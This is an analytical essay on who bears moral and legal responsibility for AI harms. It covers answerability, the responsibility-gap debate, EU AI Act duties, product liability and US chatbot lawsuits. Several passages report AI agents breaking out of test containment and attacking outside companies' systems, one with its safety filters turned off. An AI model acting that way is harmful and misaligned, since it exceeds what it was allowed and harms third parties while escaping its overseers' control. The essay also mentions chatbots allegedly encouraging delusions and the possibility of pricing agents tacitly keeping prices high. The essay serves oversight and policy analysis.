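Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that one party's moral responsibility doesn't reduce another's: "Responsibility is not a pie". Their example is a professor whose AI agent handles her correspondence. If the agent sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, the professor owes the manuscript's author an explanation of what she told the agent about confidential work. If the agent failed to follow her instructions, the company that supplied it also owes an explanation. The author can demand a full answer from each, and the company's answer doesn't cancel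 the professor's obligation.

Another reason to reject the idea that responsibility is a fixed quantity is that a company could then reduce its share by involving more people. A vendor could hire someone to click "approve" on every alert, give them two seconds for each, and pass on half of its responsibility without making anyone safer. Some of the numerical scoring rules discussed earlier have this consequence.

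Still, one party's wrongdoing sometimes reduces another's blame. If a vendor lies about its detector's error rate, the school district is less to blame for relying on the detector. This is because the lie left the district without the knowledge it needed, not because there is a fixed amount of blame to divide between them. If the district knew the figure was false and bought the detector anyway, the vendor's lie would be just as bad and the district would have no excuse.

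This argument also allows for degrees of blame. A recruiter who failed to question one rejection is less to blame than a developer who hid a known flaw, because the recruiter had less power and did less wrong. That comparison does not require their blame to add up to 100 percent.

### Assigning responsibility by layer

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* proposes tracing the human choices behind an AI system through five layers. The first is the objective, which sets what training will reward. The second is training, including the choice of data. The third is deployment, where a company chooses the audience, instructions and safeguards. The fourth is use, and the fifth is the continuing duty to watch for harm and respond to it. People at each layer are more responsible the more specifically they intended the output and the more easily they could have foreseen that kind of harm.

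The proposal answers developers who say that nobody can predict what a model will write. Its example is a die that does damage whenever it lands on the same number five times in a row. The manufacturer can't predict any particular roll, but can calculate that a fair die will do damage in one of every 1,296 sets of five rolls on average, or about 0.08 percent of the time. (The article gives 0.01 percent, which is the chance for one particular number.) If a million people each roll the die five times, the manufacturer can foresee that about 770 of them will suffer damage, without knowing which ones.

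OpenAI has estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which comes to about 630,000 people if the product has 900 million weekly users. OpenAI therefore can't say it didn't expect people in that condition to use its product, though the estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill.

The scheme's first weakness is that foreseeability depends on how broadly we describe the harm. Every developer of a medical chatbot can foresee that it will sometimes give bad advice, but few could foresee that it would tell someone with the symptoms of a brain bleed to lie down in a dark room. The breadth of the description can therefore make developers responsible for nearly everything or almost nothing. The article refers to "categories" of harm but has no rule for how wide a category should be.

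Another difficulty is that the article lets a clear warning move responsibility from the designer to the user. A warning that a chatbot can be wrong doesn't tell a patient which answer is wrong, so it may just turn the patient into the moral crumple zone. To shift responsibility fairly, a warning has to give people something they can act on, such as a list of symptoms for which they should call an ambulance whatever the chatbot says.

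The scheme also gives the parties proportional shares, which makes sense for compensation, but applying it to blame again treats blame as a fixed quantity. It covers structural harms poorly because it examines the choices behind one system at a time. With the ten employers, a check of every layer at every company might find only sensible choices, since the harm comes from all ten making the same choice. The scheme has no layer for the regulator that could have noticed this pattern.

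Baum and colleagues divide responsibility differently, by the stage at which oversight of an agent failed. If the professor gave the agent poor instructions or never read its records, she is at fault. If the software couldn't represent her instructions properly, or the agent ignored them, the software's supplier is responsible. This division is more useful after an accident, because investigators can use it to decide which records to examine. But it covers only one person with one agent, and Baum and colleagues leave cases with several agents and several owners for later work.

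### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think AI creates a *responsibility gap*, in which a system causes harm but no person had enough control or foresight to be responsible for it. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* describes a case that seems to fit, apparently the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. During a test, an AI agent took about 17,600 recorded actions over four and a half days and got into the systems of a company that wasn't involved in the test. Nobody had told it to do this or approved the individual steps.

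But people chose to run the agent with its safety filters off and to have it pursue a high score on a hacking test. Even without foreseeing any of its 17,600 actions, they could know that such an agent might attack the wrong target. People who argue for a responsibility gap often look for control at the moment of harm and overlook the earlier decision to use a system that nobody could control at that moment.

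One way to fill the gap would be to hold the AI itself responsible. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, tests this against three conditions from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. A responsible agent must face a choice between better and worse options, be able to judge them, and have enough control to act on that judgment. Dai accepts that AI systems may be able to represent complicated moral judgments, but argues that this doesn't give them the control that responsibility requires. Her paper came out before agents could work alone for days, and an agent that can refuse a task has more control than the chatbots of 2024 did. Even if an agent met all three conditions, the people who trained and deployed it would not be excused, because one party's responsibility doesn't necessarily reduce another's.

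The idea of a responsibility gap is still useful as a warning against inventing a culprit. Sometimes a harm happens even though everyone has taken reasonable care, and people who feel pressure to blame somebody may blame whoever was closest. But the idea offers no guidance on what people should do next. It equates the absence of blame with the absence of all responsibility, when someone may still owe the victim an explanation, help or a change of practice.

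Baum and colleagues try to close the gap with *strict moral answerability*, the duty to explain and justify one's conduct whether or not one was at fault. Suppose the professor's agent declines so many meetings over several weeks that a student gets no supervision. The professor must answer to the student even if she wrote careful instructions and checked the agent's work. She might justify the pattern by showing that the other commitments were more urgent, or excuse it by showing that she could not reasonably have noticed the problem. She is open to blame only if she can do neither.

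The philosopher David Shoemaker's work suggests the objection that people can't answer for a harm they had no opportunity to avoid. Baum and colleagues reply that the professor had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against harms of that kind. This reply is convincing for someone who chose to use an agent and set its instructions, but less so for an employee whose manager made those decisions.

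The victim may also get only an explanation, since answerability doesn't determine who should pay. For some structural harms, everyone involved could give a good explanation and the problem would remain. If several sellers' pricing agents keep prices high without any agreement, each seller can truthfully say that it told its agent to make a profit within the law. Customers would still be overpaying, and somebody would still have to change the market.

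## How does the law divide duties between developers and deployers?

A legislature can require someone to prevent a harm without first deciding who would be to blame for it. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, duties for general-purpose models (such as those behind ChatGPT) depend on what the model can do. Duties for "high-risk" AI systems depend on what people use them for, and some of those duties fall on deployers.

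The AI Act's roles don't quite match the split between developer and deployer. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, a provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal purposes. If a software company builds a hiring product on another company's model and sells it to an employer, there are two providers and one deployer, and each of the three can have different duties.

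### Duties that depend on what a model can do

Since August 2, 2025, every provider of a general-purpose model has had to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Safety testing is required only for models with *systemic risk*, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* defines as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, with effects that can spread widely.

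The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, although the Commission can set the presumption aside or extend it to other models. inno3, a French consultancy, counts about a dozen companies above the threshold. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, just under the threshold, and 1.2 × 10²⁵ to train on 20 trillion, which is over it. How customers use the model doesn't affect the count. The count is also only a rough guide to capability, since a developer with better methods could build a stronger model with less computing.

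Providers above the threshold must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (red teaming), and report serious incidents. Most of this is model-level evaluation, but activeMind.legal's *Article 55* shows that providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release and use. A developer therefore can't rely on benchmarks alone if the danger comes from how people use the model.

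The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An implementing regulation, in force since August 10, covers how providers must give access to a model and how the Commission chooses independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

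### Duties that depend on how people use a system

An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its purpose is on a list that includes uses in employment, education, credit and law enforcement. The same model can therefore be subject to the high-risk rules when it is used to rank job applicants but not when it is used to draft a newsletter.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, test its accuracy and robustness, and design it so that people can oversee it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, describes the risks these rules address as "inherent to AI systems" and lists bias, unpredictable behavior and poor accuracy among them. So how a system is used determines whether the rules apply, but much of what the provider must test is a property of the system.

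The deployer's duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26*. An employer with a high-risk hiring product would have to:

- follow the provider's instructions;
- assign human overseers who have the competence, training, authority and support they need;
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative;
- monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months;
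- tell workers' representatives, affected workers and applicants that it is using the system.

If the employer has reason to think the system could be dangerous even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. The requirement to support the overseers could protect a recruiter from becoming a moral crumple zone, because an employer that gave someone ten seconds to review each rejection would have trouble showing that it had provided this support.

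Some deployers must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. These include public bodies and private companies that provide public services, according to Taylor Wessing, another law firm. They have to describe how often they will use the system, whom it will affect, what could go wrong and what they would do about it. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a deployment-level evaluation in advance. But a deployer could complete the assessment on paper, since neither this duty nor Article 26 requires a drill or a trial with real users.

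None of these high-risk rules applies yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the July amendments postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products. The stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, and its maker can keep selling new units of the same design. A company could launch a hiring product in November 2027 and avoid the rules for as long as it made no significant design changes. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design stays the same. For now, the EU enforces the duties that depend on capability, but most of those that depend on use have not taken effect.

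The two kinds of duty also have different supervisors. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and, with some exceptions, systems that a company builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT. National authorities supervise other deployers. If an employer misused ChatGPT to rank applicants, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI and a national authority would supervise the employer, although explaining the harm might require both companies' records. A national authority can ask the AI Office to look into a provider, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will.

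### When a deployer takes on a provider's duties

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, which belongs to the postponed chapter, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that instructs a general chatbot to score applicants would probably meet the last condition, and would then have to do the same testing and documentation as a specialist vendor.

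A modification counts as substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in its assessment and the change either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. For example, if a vendor has assessed its hiring product with pass marks from 60 to 80, an employer that raises the mark from 60 to 80 remains a deployer, even if it then rejects twice as many applicants.

The original provider stops being responsible for the changed system, but it has to help the new provider. Under the 2026 amendments, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. Companies that refuse can now be fined. These rules are sensible because deployers rarely know how a model fails.

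However, the duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer could apparently avoid the duty by adding a sentence to its terms of use, even if it knew that customers ignored that sentence. Another paragraph requires suppliers of models and providers of high-risk systems to agree in writing on what information and access the supplier will give. The employer may get some of the same help this way, but it would have to negotiate with a much larger company.

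### A ban with duties on both sides

One rule already in effect divides responsibility for a harm between provider and deployer more directly. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic, nonconsensual sexual images of identifiable people.

A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system intended to make such images, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it has not taken reasonable safety measures. The European Union suggests measures such as training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and detecting abuse by users, so the provider can act on the model, the system or the deployment. The ban doesn't stop anyone from developing the underlying capability. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such images.

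The amendments also require a company whose product is meant to make intimate images to provide a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the pictured person's consent. This puts the check in the product, where someone can supply the information about consent that a model can't detect. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

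### Does the research exemption cover agents that escaped?

The first big test of the Commission's new powers concerns the OpenAI and Anthropic agents that got into outside organizations' systems during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether the models run in environments they can't break out of. That question concerns the developer's containment, but the duty behind it exists because of the model's capabilities.

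As of December 6, 2026, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation. Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any EU-based organizations.

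The companies may not have been subject to the Act when the incidents happened. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of a model before the model goes on the market, and some lawyers point out that both incidents happened during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research before release, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. Lawmakers wanted to protect scientific freedom and avoid burdening products that didn't exist yet.

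The exemption covers only what happens before a model goes on the market. If a company was testing a model it already sold, the wording gives it much less protection, so investigators need to establish which models were involved and when each was released.

Article 2(8) also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. The phrase seems to mean planned trials of a product outside the laboratory. Both companies meant to keep their models isolated, so it would be odd to call a test a real-world trial just because the isolation failed and an agent attacked a real company.

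The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which requires a provider to assess risks from a model's *development*, among others. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this reading, a company that sells a model with systemic risk can't ignore dangers that arise while it tests the model. The argument is weaker for a model that the company has never released, because the exemption applies directly to such a model.

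The AI safety organization Apollo Research interprets the exemption to end when a company deploys a system, even if only its own staff use it. On this reading, the Act would cover a coding agent that a laboratory uses every day, but not experiments on unfinished models. Apollo acknowledges that the legal status of general-purpose models used internally is uncertain. The exemption was easier to defend when an experiment could affect outsiders only after it became a product, but agents with hacking skills can now affect them before release.

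### Compensation for defective software

An investigation under the AI Act can lead to a fine, but victims don't receive the money. Their best route to compensation may be the EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). It covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, while the previous rules still apply to older products.

The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but it excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the manufacturer presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it, and whether it can keep learning after it goes on sale. If the product is meant to prevent harm, they also consider whether it failed to do so. This could help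 a student wounded by a gun that a detector missed.

A victim has to prove the defect, the injury and that one caused the other, but not that anybody was careless. The defect can be in a warning or an interface as well as in the model. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely.

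The company that sells the finished product is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component, which can be a model. A component maker can escape liability if the larger product's design caused the defect. In the hypothetical dosing error, this defense would be available to the developer of the chatbot's model but not to the company that connected the chatbot to the pharmacy form.

After the sale, a manufacturer stays liable for defects that come from its own updates or from its failure to provide an update needed for safety. Someone else who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it to others counts as its manufacturer, but is not liable for a defect in a part that the modification did not affect. A company that retrains a downloaded model and sells the result would therefore be liable for dangerous behavior that the retraining introduced.

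Under the directive, a victim can also be compensated before anyone divides the harm into shares. If a defective detector and a school's poor procedure together cause an injury worth €100,000, the manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the student because the school was also at fault. It can seek a contribution from the school afterwards if national law allows. The directive doesn't make the school liable for using a product badly, so a claim against the school would rest on national negligence law.

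The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. A student who was wrongfully arrested might have a claim if they developed post-traumatic stress, but not if they were only frightened and humiliated. Discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial losses aren't enough by themselves to support a claim.

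### What American plaintiffs say is defective

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, so its courts are working out the division case by case. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight other states followed on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

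These complaints combine different kinds of defect. If ChatGPT encourages a delusion because its training rewarded agreement, the defect is in the model. If the product lets a distressed child keep talking for hours without involving a parent, the defect is in the product's design. If parents never learned of a known danger, the warnings were inadequate, and if the company told them the product was safe, the marketing was misleading. The marketing claim may be the easiest to prove, because a state can compare what the company said with what it knew, without having to show whether a harmful answer came from the model's parameters or from its instructions. But a company could comply with a judgment on marketing by changing its advertisements without changing the chatbot.

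The most informative ruling so far is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about design defects, such as a failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in it. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

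This line between design and expression differs from the one between deployment and model. Training that makes a chatbot cling to lonely users is arguably a design choice, but its effects appear only in the chatbot's words. The judge also let claims proceed against Google on the theory that it had helped supply a component, the underlying model. She ruled only on whether the case could continue, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or which company's part of it was defective.

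Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). A judgment against a company that can't pay does little for a victim, so it matters whether courts also let people sue the model's supplier. The settlement leaves that question open for other cases.

### Rules for the model and promises about the company

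New federal proposals focus on the laboratories that train the most capable models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that the law require these companies to assess their models' risks and accept outside testing, and that it let the government block training runs that are too risky. Amodei also wants evaluators to work inside the companies, and wants the companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

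Risk assessments, outside tests and the power to stop training all concern the model. Placing evaluators inside a laboratory is a control on the company, and could reveal containment problems that a test of the finished model would miss. The waiting period restricts an unusual kind of deployment, in which the developer is also the deployer and uses the model for its own research. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it was supposed to control (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). The objection has some force if small competitors would have to meet the same requirements, and less if the rules apply only to companies that can easily afford them.

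The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These commitments concern how a company is run. An auditor could confirm that a laboratory always followed its containment procedure without knowing whether the procedure would contain a stronger model, unless the new standards require someone to test it.

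Neither plan would have changed much at Kenwood High School, because Omnilert doesn't train frontier models and the school district isn't an AI company.

### Harms that fall between the rules

The European rules might not cover a detector like Kenwood's either. It isn't a general-purpose model, and the high-risk list's entry on education covers matters such as admissions, grading and cheating in exams. Unless another entry applied, a school could connect the detector to the police without any duty under Article 26 to train the person who checks the alerts. A student who was harmed might win compensation under negligence law, but that law wouldn't require the school to run a drill before using the detector.

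Information about failures can also get lost between companies. Providers of models with systemic risk have to report serious incidents, but *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels research center CERRE, finds no such duty for providers of other general-purpose models. The Act also doesn't require those providers and the companies that build on their models to share such information with each other. If a smaller model gave dangerous advice about mixing medicines, a company that noticed could fix its own product without telling anyone, leaving the problem in other products. Near misses are even less likely to be reported. An incident counts as serious only if it leads to a result such as death, major damage or a breach of fundamental rights law, so the reporting duty doesn't cover a false alarm that an officer cancels two seconds before the police are called.

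People who use AI for personal reasons aren't deployers. A student who makes fake nude pictures of a classmate at home may be committing a crime under other laws, but the Act's duties apply to the company that supplied the tool.

The largest gap is in harms that no single system or deployer produces. Ten employers could each buy a compliant hiring product, train their reviewers and keep their logs, and all reject the same qualified people. Nobody would have a duty to compare the ten sets of records. The applicants could complain to a regulator or ask for an explanation of each decision, but ten accurate explanations wouldn't reveal the pattern unless someone compared them. The Product Liability Directive wouldn't help them, because losing a job offer is a purely financial loss, which it doesn't cover. Discrimination law might help if the rejected people were disproportionately old or female,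 but not if the shared error had nothing to do with a protected group.

Pricing agents that keep prices high without communicating raise a similar problem for competition law, which mostly prohibits agreements between companies. The Act's definition of systemic risk is broad enough to include damage to "society as a whole", so the Commission could try to use it against such harms. But each model's provider has a separate duty to reduce that risk, and none can see how competitors' models behave in the same market.
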